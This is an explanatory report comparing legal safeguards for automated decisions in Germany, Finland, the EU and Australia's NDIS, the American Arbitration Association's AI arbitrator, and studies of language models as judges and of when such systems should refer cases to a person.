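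None of these audits set out to count taxpayers who had paid too much, perhaps because the filters are meant to protect revenue. The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors describe them as a check for potential losses of tax revenue, and a woman who forgets to claim a deduction of €6,273 causes no such loss. But according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, section 88(1) requires the authorities to consider all relevant circumstances, including those in the taxpayer's favour, so a filter that looks only for lost revenue covers only part of that duty.

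### Discretion and margin of assessment in German administrative law

Tax offices follow the Fiscal Code, while most other German authorities follow the Administrative Procedure Act or a state law modelled on it. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a computer to issue a decision alone only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Section 24 requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider any facts a person provides that are relevant to their case and that the automatic procedure would miss.

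In the invented heating grant example, the office could not lawfully issue an automatic refusal to the man with 1,040 euros a month and heavy medical bills, because it has a hardship power that a person must consider using. If the widow told the office that 200 euros of her income is compensation, section 24 would require it to consider that.

German law recognises a *margin of assessment* only where the courts accept an authority's judgement on a question instead of deciding it themselves, as they do with the marking of some examinations. For most vague terms, judges assume that there is one right answer and that they can find it. Section 35a keeps computers from exercising discretion, but it does not stop them from applying most vague terms, however doubtful the case. "Lives alone" is very probably one of these terms, so a computer could decide whether it describes the woman whose grandson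 sleeps on her sofa.

The strictest wording, in section 35a, does not govern tax and social benefits, where the largest numbers of decisions are made. Birner (2023), in *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens*, a dissertation on the 2017 reform, examines section 35a together with the parallel provisions for those two areas. The parallel provisions allow automated decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and they contain no express ban on automating discretion. One can argue that a decision involving discretion always gives such a reason, but the legislature did not say so.

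### Finland: rules first, and a person for the rest

Finland changed its Administrative Procedure Act with effect from 1 May 2023, after an ombudsman criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. An authority may now let a computer decide a matter only if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The result must follow from processing rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the law, which rules out a system that learns its own criteria from past decisions.

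Cases that the rules cannot resolve go to an official, but the computer may still finish them. In a Finnish version of the heating office, a clerk could decide whether the woman with the grandson lives alone and enter the answer, and the computer would do the rest. The British Nationality Act program handled a minister's discretion in much the same way, by taking the minister's decision as an input.

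The person affected must normally be able to ask for a free reconsideration, and a computer may not decide that request. This condition does not apply when the original decision simply grants what the person asked for. A related statute requires the authority to document its processing rules, test them, monitor the results and, before it puts the system into use, adopt a signed formal decision that sets out which cases the computer decides.

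### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as authorities. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and contains safeguards for the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Section 155(4) falls under the third exception, and the free-text field is one of its safeguards.

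For years the word "solely" weakened the rule, because it was unclear who had made the decision when a computer produced a number and an employee signed the letter. The Court of Justice of the European Union resolved part of this question on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender decided.

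The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because the lender could say that a person had decided and the credit agency could say that it had decided nothing. The ruling moved the legal test from who signs to what determines the outcome, at least when one organisation calculates and another acts. It seems natural to apply the same reasoning within a single organisation, which would raise problems for arrangements like Australia's aged-care system, where delegates have to approve results they cannot change. But the Court did not have to decide such a case.

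Article 22 gives an applicant the right to have a person consider her case, usually after the computer has decided it, but it does not require the program to detect that the case is unusual.

### Australia's 2026 law on disability insurance

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, costs more than A$50 billion a year. A bill to slow the scheme's growth and reduce fraud also contained a part on automation. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), the government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026 and a Senate committee had until 16 June to report.

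Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026), and the newsletter abilityNEWS (2026) gives 20 August as the date of assent. The automation part was due to start seven days later. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the last Senate amendments, which dealt with matters such as kickbacks, debts and round-the-clock care and did not change the automation part.

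The new provisions let the CEO of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computers to make "evaluative determinations", which cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that someone meets a requirement. Before a computer may do any of this, the CEO must publish a *standard operating procedure instrument* that turns the judgement into fixed rules. Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which sets out the government's case, explains that the answer is always yes if circumstances A, B, C or D are present, always no if E, F, G or H are present, and left to a person in every other case. For example, a computer could approve cheap equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan.

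The government's main reason is volume. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, which no staff could do by hand. Computers already handle much of this work, and the law now gives them express authority. The government also expects more consistent results, and points to several safeguards:

- The CEO must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the computer does only what a person could validly have done.
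- The agency has to publish a statement about its use of automation, and notices must tell people that a computer took the decision.
- The CEO can replace a computer's decision with a better one and backdate the change to the day of the original decision.
- Rights of review stay as they would be if a person had decided.

In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) said that expressly automating discretion was, as far as they knew, unprecedented in Australian law. They proposed forbidding it in general, except for decisions that clearly benefit the person. People with Disability Australia, in *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), asked Parliament to prohibit automated decision-making. New Zealand had just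 set the limit that Brennan and colleagues wanted. When its parliament passed a welfare law in May, the government said in *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that computers would decide only straightforward matters that need no discretion.

Their objection to the CEO's power of correction is hard to answer. Only the CEO may use that power, so staff who see a wrong decision cannot replace it, and the CEO has no duty to consider a request. If one claim in a thousand were decided wrongly, one person would have 660 decisions a day to correct. Participants can still ask for ordinary review, but they first have to know that something is wrong.

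Brennan and colleagues also worried that participants might lose internal review, since the CEO normally cannot review their own decisions and the law treats the computer's decisions as the CEO's. The memorandum partly addresses this concern, because another provision expressly lets the CEO review the computer's decisions. Brennan and colleagues also complained that every example the government had given showed a computer rejecting a claim. The equipment example in the revised memorandum is an approval.

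How much the law allows is less clear than either side suggests. UTS (2026), the university that houses the institute, published an opinion piece warning that computers could decide a person's support needs and access to funding. The government says it left its new planning system off the list of provisions that can be automated because that work was unfinished, and included section 33, on existing plans, only so that computers can sort supports into groups. But the law lists the whole of section 33, which governs what goes into a plan, and according to a note, any action under a listed provision can be automated. The minister can also add provisions by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. The critics' reading is therefore at least possible, whatever the agency now intends.

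The planning model announced in 2025 gives reason for concern. As Brennan and colleagues describe it, staff would interview a participant using a tool called I-CAN. They could not change the budget it produces, only request another assessment with different inputs.

Australia does not yet have general rules for automated decision-making by federal agencies. By 2024, 46 provisions in Australian statutes let computers make decisions, each with its own safeguards or none. The robodebt inquiry recommended a common legal framework in 2023, and the government consulted on one in late 2024. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The aim is "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making". Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal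 agencies*, dates the announcement to 21 July, just over five weeks before the NDIS provisions were due to start. Parliament therefore authorised the broadest kind of automation before the general safeguards were in place. An independent review of the NDIS changes will begin in October 2027, but the law does not require it to cover automation.

### Who decides that nothing needs weighing

Each of these statutes separates cases that a computer may decide from cases that need a person, and somebody has to do the separating:

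| | What a computer may decide alone | Who draws the line | How a case reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| German income tax | Returns that give no reason for an official to act | Tax authorities, through the filters, and the taxpayer | Filter, random selection, an official's choice or the free-text field |
| Other German authorities | Decisions without discretion or margin of assessment, if a law permits it | Legislature, then the authority | The authority must consider individual facts that people report |
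| Finland | Matters that rules written in advance can resolve | The authority, in documented rules | An official handles what the rules cannot, and any request for reconsideration |
| Australia's NDIS | Listed decisions, including evaluative ones | Parliament and the minister, then the CEO | No listed circumstance applies, the CEO steps in or the person seeks review |

In practice, the authority that wants to automate largely decides for itself, everywhere, what the statute allows. It determines which questions are routine and writes the rules. A court can disagree only after someone has challenged a decision. A ban on automating discretion also helps only if the authority notices that it has discretion. Australia's employment department did not notice that it had gained discretion over jobseeker payments, and a rule like section 35a would not have alerted it.

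The Australian instrument has the advantage of making the CEO write down how a discretion will be used, so outsiders can read the list and object to it. The danger is that a listed circumstance always leads to the same decision. Suppose the instrument refuses any claim for a wheelchair cushion within a year of the last one, and a participant needs a second cushion within the year because her first burned in a house fire. Her claim matches the circumstance for refusal exactly, so the computer would not send it to a person. Applying the rule without considering her situation would normally count as fettering a discretion, and whether courts will read the new law as allowing it is an open question.

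### People who do not know that their case is unusual

A free-text field would help the woman with the burned cushion, because she would mention the fire if asked. It would also help the taxpayer who is arguing with the previous owner of her house. Both know the relevant fact and can guess that it matters.

The exit route does much less for the widow with the injury compensation, who has no reason to think that the source of her income matters and so leaves the field empty. People with tax advisers are better placed to use it, so it probably works best for those who could have defended themselves anyway. The field can also fail if thousands of taxpayers use it to repeat what they have entered elsewhere, because officials will start to skim it.

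Specific questions would help more applicants than an empty box, because people can answer a question such as "Does any of this money compensate you for an injury?" without legal knowledge. But a designer who thinks of that question can also add a field for the answer. The applicants at risk are those whose circumstances nobody thought of, and specific questions would not help them.

For taxpayers who would not think to mention a relevant fact, Germany's duty to check a random sample of returns is probably more useful than the free-text field, because it does not depend on the taxpayer. An official who goes through the whole return with the person and asks what happened that year can discover a problem, such as dry rot, that the filter would miss and the taxpayer would not mention. This only works if officials look for overpaid tax as carefully as for underpaid tax and have enough time.

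## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs arbitrations, launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. In *arbitration*, two sides agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court. The AI arbitrator drafts the decision, called the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. Unlike a German tax return, which has one free-text field for facts that fit nowhere else, the AI arbitrator works almost entirely from free text.

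The software relies on language models, which generate text from written instructions. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* explains that the designers restrict the models to defined collections of documents and use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it writes. The designers fix the instructions in advance, as with other rule-bound systems, but the parties can describe their situation in their own words. If the widow with the injury compensation had explained her income in a letter, such a system could have considered where the money came from without a special field. However, no list of fields shows where the programmed scope ends, so much depends on which cases the association accepts.

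### Which disputes the system accepts

At launch, the system took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. According to the American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), all other cases stayed in ordinary arbitration. *AI Arbitrator is paving the way for the future of dispute resolution*, by the law firm Hinckley Allen, adds that the amount in dispute could not exceed $25,000 and reports a plan to raise that limit and admit commercial disputes by the summer of 2026.

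On 4 May 2026, Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, described the extension to commercial cases as still planned. According to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the service now covers both commercial and construction cases, again only those with two parties and decided on documents alone. The page does not mention a ceiling. According to the association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026, version 1.6 of the software also accepted only claims for money and could not produce a binding award in California.

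The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). Unless it has since added other awards, the commercial cases differ considerably from its training data. Disputes over software licences or spoiled fruit shipments raise questions that are rarely resolved in construction awards.

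### A tiler's claim, from filing to award

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) took effect on the day of the launch. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) dates the rules to 18 February 2026 and describes the same main steps.

Suppose a tiler claims $18,000 from a building contractor for work on a hotel. The contractor disputes $6,000 of it, for extra work that needed written approval under the contract. The tiler has none, but he has signed a statement that the site manager told him to go ahead. The manager has signed a statement saying they never had that conversation.

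The tiler files his claim online, with a short description of the dispute, and pays $2,500. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration and the tiler gets his money back.

This step screens out some unsuitable cases. A dispute that also involves the tile manufacturer has too many parties, and a demand for the return of the tiler's tools is not a claim for money. But the tiler's case passes, because it has two parties, concerns money and rests on documents, including the two signed statements. The rules do not require anyone to disclose that the result depends on which witness is telling the truth.

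The contractor could refuse because it wants an arbitrator to hear the manager in person, but a party without a lawyer may not foresee that this could matter. Like the German free-text field, consent therefore mainly protects people who already know why their case is unusual. Consent also depends on the design of the screens. Before version 1.6, the software selected a binding award by default, so a party could end up with one without deliberately choosing it.

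Each side then has ten business days to submit arguments and evidence, and the tiler has another ten to reply. The software extracts the claims and describes the documents, and the parties correct any mistakes. The software then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and both sides can comment. The tiler will notice if his claim has been wrongly recorded as $12,000, but checking the summary won't reveal a better legal argument that he never thought of. An accurate summary would include both statements about the conversation, and both sides could confirm it without realising that documents alone may not settle the question.

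The case continues even if one side submits nothing, which leaves only the other side to check the summary. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), an update from January, explains that the software flags missing material for the human arbitrator. That warning can be wrong. A known fault in version 1.6 can make a page show that the claimant submitted no statement when he did. An arbitrator who trusted the page could overlook the tiler's main document. The release notes advise users who see this fault to contact the association, which will check that the arbitrator has everything.

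The software selects the human arbitrator from the association's list, and either side can object. The arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments and edits the list of key issues. The software then analyses each issue and drafts an award, which the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite completely. The arbitrator therefore has far more power to override the software than Australia's aged-care assessors have. However, the award is due within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback, except in unusual circumstances.

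At this point an attentive arbitrator might notice that the tiler's $6,000 depends on whom to believe. But the arbitrator cannot question the manager, because there is no hearing and the arbitrator may consider only what the parties submitted.

### When a dispute proves unsuitable midway

In the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025, the association said that the system was not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases. The law firm Quinn Emanuel names the credibility of witnesses as something that calls for human judgement. The rules, however, do not mention credibility. They allow a case to leave the system in three situations:

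- Both parties agree to remove it.
- It involves more than two parties.
- The association decides that it does not fit the platform.

The tiler cannot leave the AI process on his own once he realises that he needs a hearing. If the contractor thinks its manager is more convincing in writing than in person, it has good reason to refuse consent. The tiler would then have to persuade the association, and the rules give no criteria or deadline for its decision.

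The human arbitrator has no express power to remove a case either, though they could presumably alert the association. A general provision lets the association or the arbitrator decide what to do in situations the rules do not address. An arbitrator might use it to arrange a hearing, but the tiler could not count on that. The rules also contain no procedure for the software to abstain.

If the tiler left late, he would also lose the $2,500, about 14% of his claim, because the association refunds it only if the other side does not consent at the start. The rules do not specify whether his documents and the software's summaries would carry over to ordinary arbitration.

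### Savings claims and missing results

The association estimates that the system resolves disputes 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. It gave almost the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing on construction disputes. The product page now displays them for commercial cases too, although the answers further down the page mention only construction.

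Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a different estimate from the association, that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. A fall from 75 days to 45 is a 40% reduction, and one from 60 to 30 is 50%, both well above the 20–25% on the website. The deadlines in the November 2025 rules add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, without counting the time for feedback on the summary, so most cases could finish in 30–45 calendar days only if the parties filed early.

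The product page, published answers and release notes do not say how many cases have been decided or what share of drafts arbitrators changed, and they include no independent evaluation. The product page names 17 arbitrators, which suggests a fairly small operation. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, an introduction to a video on oversight, mentions evaluations of reliability and possible bias.

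The association disclosed two faults in its release notes. Before version 1.6, an arbitrator could move on to the amounts of an award without completing the required review of the key issues. The software could also use its analysis of an issue before that analysis was complete. The association fixed both, but did not state in the notes whether they had affected any awards.

### Whether reviewers correct the draft

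The association makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding errors in the draft. Only the arbitrator can do this, because the parties do not see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. In March 2026, Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted that the association had not published firm guidance on how thoroughly arbitrators must review the material.

An award from Quebec shows that a professional arbitrator can fail to check AI output. In August 2025 Michel Jeanniot decided a dispute between ARIHQ, an association of residential care providers, and the public health agency Santé Québec. The Quebec Superior Court set his award aside on 22 April 2026. Mondaq's *The Setting Aside Of An Arbitral Award Caused By AI "Hallucinations"* reports that the academic works and court decisions behind his core legal reasoning either did not exist or were unrelated to the points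 he cited them for, and that he cited no others for his legal conclusions. The court held that he had improperly delegated part of his authority and given up his duty to check the result independently.

Jeanniot was not using the association's AI arbitrator, and one case that reached court doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors. The association's system should make invented references less likely, because it works from defined documents and its drafts cite the case record. An arbitrator can quickly check a cited invoice, but omissions are harder to spot. For example, even if every citation is correct, a draft could reject the tiler's $6,000 claim for lack of written approval and never consider whether the contractor had routinely paid for extra work without it.

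The Catala test also gives reason for caution, because most of the law students willing to certify the code had missed its mistake. But those students were beginners reading code, while the association's arbitrators are experienced, read ordinary English and are trained to review AI analyses.

Working conditions may matter as much as skill in how well an arbitrator checks the AI's draft. The arbitrator starts from a complete draft and has only a few days. The association also promotes the system as a way to handle more cases, which could give arbitrators more work but less time for each case. In September 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* reported that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. This may mean that regular users have learned where it is reliable, or that they have become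 less careful. A survey of trust cannot distinguish these explanations, and experiments with language models as judges test the draft rather than the arbitrator's review of it.

The association has old cases and a trained panel, so it could test how carefully arbitrators review draft awards by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many the arbitrators correct. The share of real drafts that arbitrators change would be less informative, because a low share could mean either good drafts or careless reading.

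### Challenging an award in a US court

If the tiler loses the $6,000, he has ten business days to ask for clerical or calculation errors to be corrected. The arbitrator may not reconsider the claim itself, so any other complaint has to go to court.

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 gives courts few grounds for setting an award aside. Bloomberg Government summarises them as cases where arbitrators exceed their powers, engage in misconduct or show bias. Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, so their review is much narrower than the judicial review that helped the Universal Credit claimants. The tiler could not overturn an award by showing that the arbitrator believed the wrong witness. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted whether even an invented citation would be enough on its own.

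The first American case on an arbitrator's alleged reliance on AI ended without resolving the issue. The American Arbitration Association had administered an arbitration that John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game store Steam, lost to its owner, Valve. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator had issued the 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final written arguments. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

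The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) recounts that LaPaglia also pointed to claims in the award that nobody had made in the proceedings, such as the claim that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. These could be signs of AI, but a human arbitrator can also add facts from memory. LaPaglia's other evidence was weaker. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a machine had written the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that the style suggested it had. Valve replied that this was LaPaglia's only purported evidence, and that his own petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

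Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 because the court had no jurisdiction. The dispute raised no question of federal law and did not involve more than $75,000, as federal courts require for disputes between citizens of different states. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) adds that the Supreme Court precedent *Badgerow* prevented her from basing jurisdiction on the underlying dispute. In June 2026, Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) still listed the dismissal as the latest development. In July, Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* noted that the case had left open when an arbitrator's use of AI becomes improper.

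The same obstacle would keep the tiler's $18,000 claim out of federal court unless he found another basis for jurisdiction, so he would probably have to go to a state court. There he could not simply argue, as LaPaglia did, that he had agreed to a human arbitrator but got an AI, because under the association's rules both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI.

But they consent to it on the understanding that a human arbitrator will review and validate that decision. If the arbitrator signed the draft without reading the evidence, the tiler could argue that the arbitrator had exceeded the powers the parties granted. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* finds that guidelines from several arbitration bodies, including the American Arbitration Association, bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to AI. The Quebec court reasoned similarly under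 a different statute. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that an award would be questionable under the Federal Arbitration Act if no human signed off on it.

California may bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The state Senate approved a bill to do so on 29 January 2026 and sent it to the Assembly, the legislature's other chamber. Horton warned that an outright ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

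For now, the tiler's main difficulty would be proof. He never sees the draft, so he cannot tell whether the arbitrator changed it. By accepting the rules, he has agreed not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. He may request documents from the case, but the association decides which are too confidential to release.

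## Language models tested as judges, and on when to decline a case

The American Arbitration Association has not published how often its AI arbitrator's drafts are right. However, researchers have given other language models cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and the models followed the law more closely than the judges did. There is much less evidence on whether a system can identify cases it should leave to a person.

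### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, this time with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The task was a simulated appeal in a war-crimes prosecution, based on materials from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The appeal had four versions, which combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant with a lower-court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it.

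A judge who applies the law strictly should respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal of the defendant. GPT-4o did this, as law students had in the same experiment. The judges responded to the portrayal and not the precedent. Posner and Saran changed GPT-4o's instructions to try to make it decide more like a judge, but they did not succeed.

Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in a crash. Participants imagined they were judges in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the experiment varied the place of the accident, the sympathy of the parties, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule makes one fact decisive, such as where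 the accident happened, while a standard requires the judge to weigh the circumstances, for instance to decide which state has the closest connection with the dispute.

GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, chose the legally correct state in 100% of runs. The 61 federal judges given the same problem chose it 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every version, though some other models did not. These perfect scores come from repeated runs of a few versions of one dispute, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on a hundred different disputes.

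### Whether the judges were wrong

Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, to match the earlier study, but they warned that calling these departures errors can be misleading. Where the law sets a standard, a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using the discretion the standard gives her. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, which is consistent with this explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

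The first paper calls the apparent weakness of human judges "actually a strength", because they can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quoted this passage. The paper also argues that GPT-4o is probably the worse judge, since it decided like the students. Posner returned to this point in a lecture in April 2026, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The lecture was reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

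The comparison with students is weaker evidence than it seems, because students' inexperience doesn't make everything they do a mistake. Someone who lost an appeal because the other side was more likeable would have good reason to prefer the students.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) measured criminal sentences against the judges' average, and every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper presents this as a sign that models with suitable instructions can sentence more accurately. But a model can easily come closer to the average because its sentences vary less than the judges' do, and the average may be wrong for a defendant whose circumstances most of the judges overlooked.

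None of this directly tests how a model handles a case that the rule-makers did not foresee. In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o ignored a legally irrelevant factor, but the widow with the injury compensation needs a decision-maker who notices a relevant one that the program leaves out. Fuller's passenger asleep in the station would be a better test, because his circumstances matter only if the court considers the statute's purpose. GPT-4o's strictness suggests that it might fine him, but Posner and Saran did not try such a case.

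Posner described a real appeal in which a federal judge had asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The policy's drafters had probably never thought about trampolines. The judge found the answer helpful, but the court resolved the appeal on another issue and never had to decide whether the answer was right.

Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision. This is a particular problem in unusual cases, because a reviewer can't rely on the written reasons to tell whether the unusual fact affected the decision.

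### Coverage and the confidence threshold

Gardner's contract program used rules and stored cases to find hard questions. Statistical systems usually use a confidence score between 0 and 1 instead. They decide a case only if the score for their answer passes a threshold, such as 0.9, and send every other case to a person.

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides itself. The *error rate among decided cases* is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If a system receives 200 claims, decides 150 and gets 6 of them wrong, its coverage is 75% and its error rate is 4%. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. The two figures have to be read together, because a system could have an error rate of zero by deciding only a few very easy claims.

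A confidence threshold helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. This is often true of borderline cases of a familiar kind. On an unfamiliar kind of case, confidence can stay high because it measures how strongly the input favours one answer over the others, not how closely the case resembles those the system learned from.

Suppose the heating office replaces its fixed rules with a statistical model that has learned from applicants whose only income was a pension. For people who meet the other conditions, it calculates its confidence in a refusal as follows:

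confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (monthly income − 1,000) ÷ 50

At an income of 1,000 euros, z is 0 and the confidence is 0.5, so the case goes to a clerk. The widow reports 1,100 euros, including her 200 euros of compensation. Her z is 2 and the confidence is 0.88, just under the threshold, so her case also goes to a clerk. If her compensation were 400 euros, z would be 6 and the confidence about 0.998, and the office would refuse her automatically, although she would be just as entitled to the grant. The compensation that makes her case unusual also raises the confidence in the wrong answer.

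Running the system twice and comparing the answers would not help her, because both runs would use the same total income and could produce the same mistake.

### What a separate detector adds

An *out-of-scope detector* is a second check that tests whether a case is of a kind the system can handle, regardless of which answer looks right. One type measures how far a new case is from the cases used to build the system. Another learns from examples labelled as suitable or unsuitable. Any case the detector flags goes to a person, even when the main system's confidence is 0.998.

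In an invented example, an office receives 1,000 cases. Of these, 950 are in scope, and the system gets 4% of them wrong. The other 50 are outside its scope, and it gets 60% of those wrong. The office then adds a detector that flags 80% of the outside cases but also, by mistake, 10% of the rest:

| | In scope | Outside scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Errors without the detector | 38 | 30 | 68 |
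| Cases referred to a person | 95 | 40 | 135 |
| Cases the system still decides | 855 | 10 | 865 |
| Errors among those (rounded) | 34 | 6 | 40 |

Coverage falls from 100% to 86.5%, and the error rate among decided cases falls from 6.8% to about 4.6%. Clerks have to read 135 files, 95 of which were in scope. Their time on those 95 is not entirely wasted, because the system would have got about four of them wrong.

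The benefit depends on how well the clerks decide. If they get 10% of the referred cases wrong, the office makes about 54 errors in total. At 20% the total is 67, and the detector makes almost no difference. The Baden-Württemberg audit of rental income suggests this is a realistic worry.

When out-of-scope cases are rarer, more of the flagged cases are false alarms. If only 5 of the 1,000 cases were outside the scope, the same detector would flag 4 of them along with about 100 ordinary ones. A clerk who finds only one out-of-scope case in every 26 flagged files may well start approving them unread, much as an arbitrator might after a long run of good drafts.

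The 80% is probably the hardest figure to establish. To measure it, designers need cases outside the system's scope, and they can collect only the kinds that somebody has already noticed. The detector also uses the same information as the main system, so it would not flag the widow if it saw only her total income.

### A tax program that can refuse

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested abstention on 100 invented American tax cases with known answers, taken from a dataset called SARA. SARA's makers edited nine sections of the federal tax code to remove ambiguity, then translated the sections and the cases by hand into Prolog, the programming language used for the British Nationality Act program.

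In the simplest method, a language model reads the statutes and the facts and calculates the tax directly. In another, it writes a Prolog program, and a *symbolic solver*, which applies encoded rules mechanically, calculates the amount. The most successful method uses the human translation of the statutes into Prolog, so the model translates only the facts of the new case. The model also receives five similar cases with their translations.

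When a Prolog program fails to run properly or takes more than ten seconds, the system abstains. In a stricter version, which also works for direct calculation, the system makes two attempts and abstains unless they produce the same amount. Jurayj and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it was correct to the nearest dollar:

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among decided cases |
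|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct calculation | 76 | 24 | 0 | 24% |
| GPT-5, two direct calculations that must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | 11% |
| GPT-5, solver with human-translated statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | 9% |
| GPT-5, the same solver method twice | 84 | 6 | 10 | 7% |
| GPT-4.1, direct calculation and solver must agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | 0% |

Requiring agreement between two direct calculations removed 15 of GPT-5's 24 errors and only three of its correct answers. In the last row, the system made no errors but decided fewer than half the cases. A system with a true error rate of 5% would still get 47 cases right in a row about one time in eleven.

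Jurayj and colleagues also assign a dollar cost to each outcome. An abstention costs $270, their figure for what an average American spends on filing a return. An overpayment costs the excess. A large underpayment costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, while a small one costs nothing.

By this measure, GPT-5 with the human-translated statutes cost $15.78 a case with one attempt and $29.28 with two. The paper's discussion attributes the lower figure to the double check, but its results table lists it under the single attempt. The double check led to five more abstentions, which account for the entire $13.50 difference. It did not reduce the cost of errors, which was $2.28 a case either way.

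A benefits office would need its own weights for errors and referrals. A wrong refusal might leave an applicant unable to pay her rent, while a referral might take half an hour of a clerk's time. An office that considers only its own interests when setting the threshold will probably refer too few cases, because referrals add to its work while errors harm the applicant.

In this test, the system declined a case when a translation failed or two attempts disagreed. No case was outside its scope, because all 100 fit the edited statutes. A program can also run without crashing and still give a badly wrong answer. When the model Llama 3.3 had to translate both the statutes and the facts, the system abstained in 56 cases and got one right. The average cost was still more than $250,000 a case, presumably because of a few absurd amounts.

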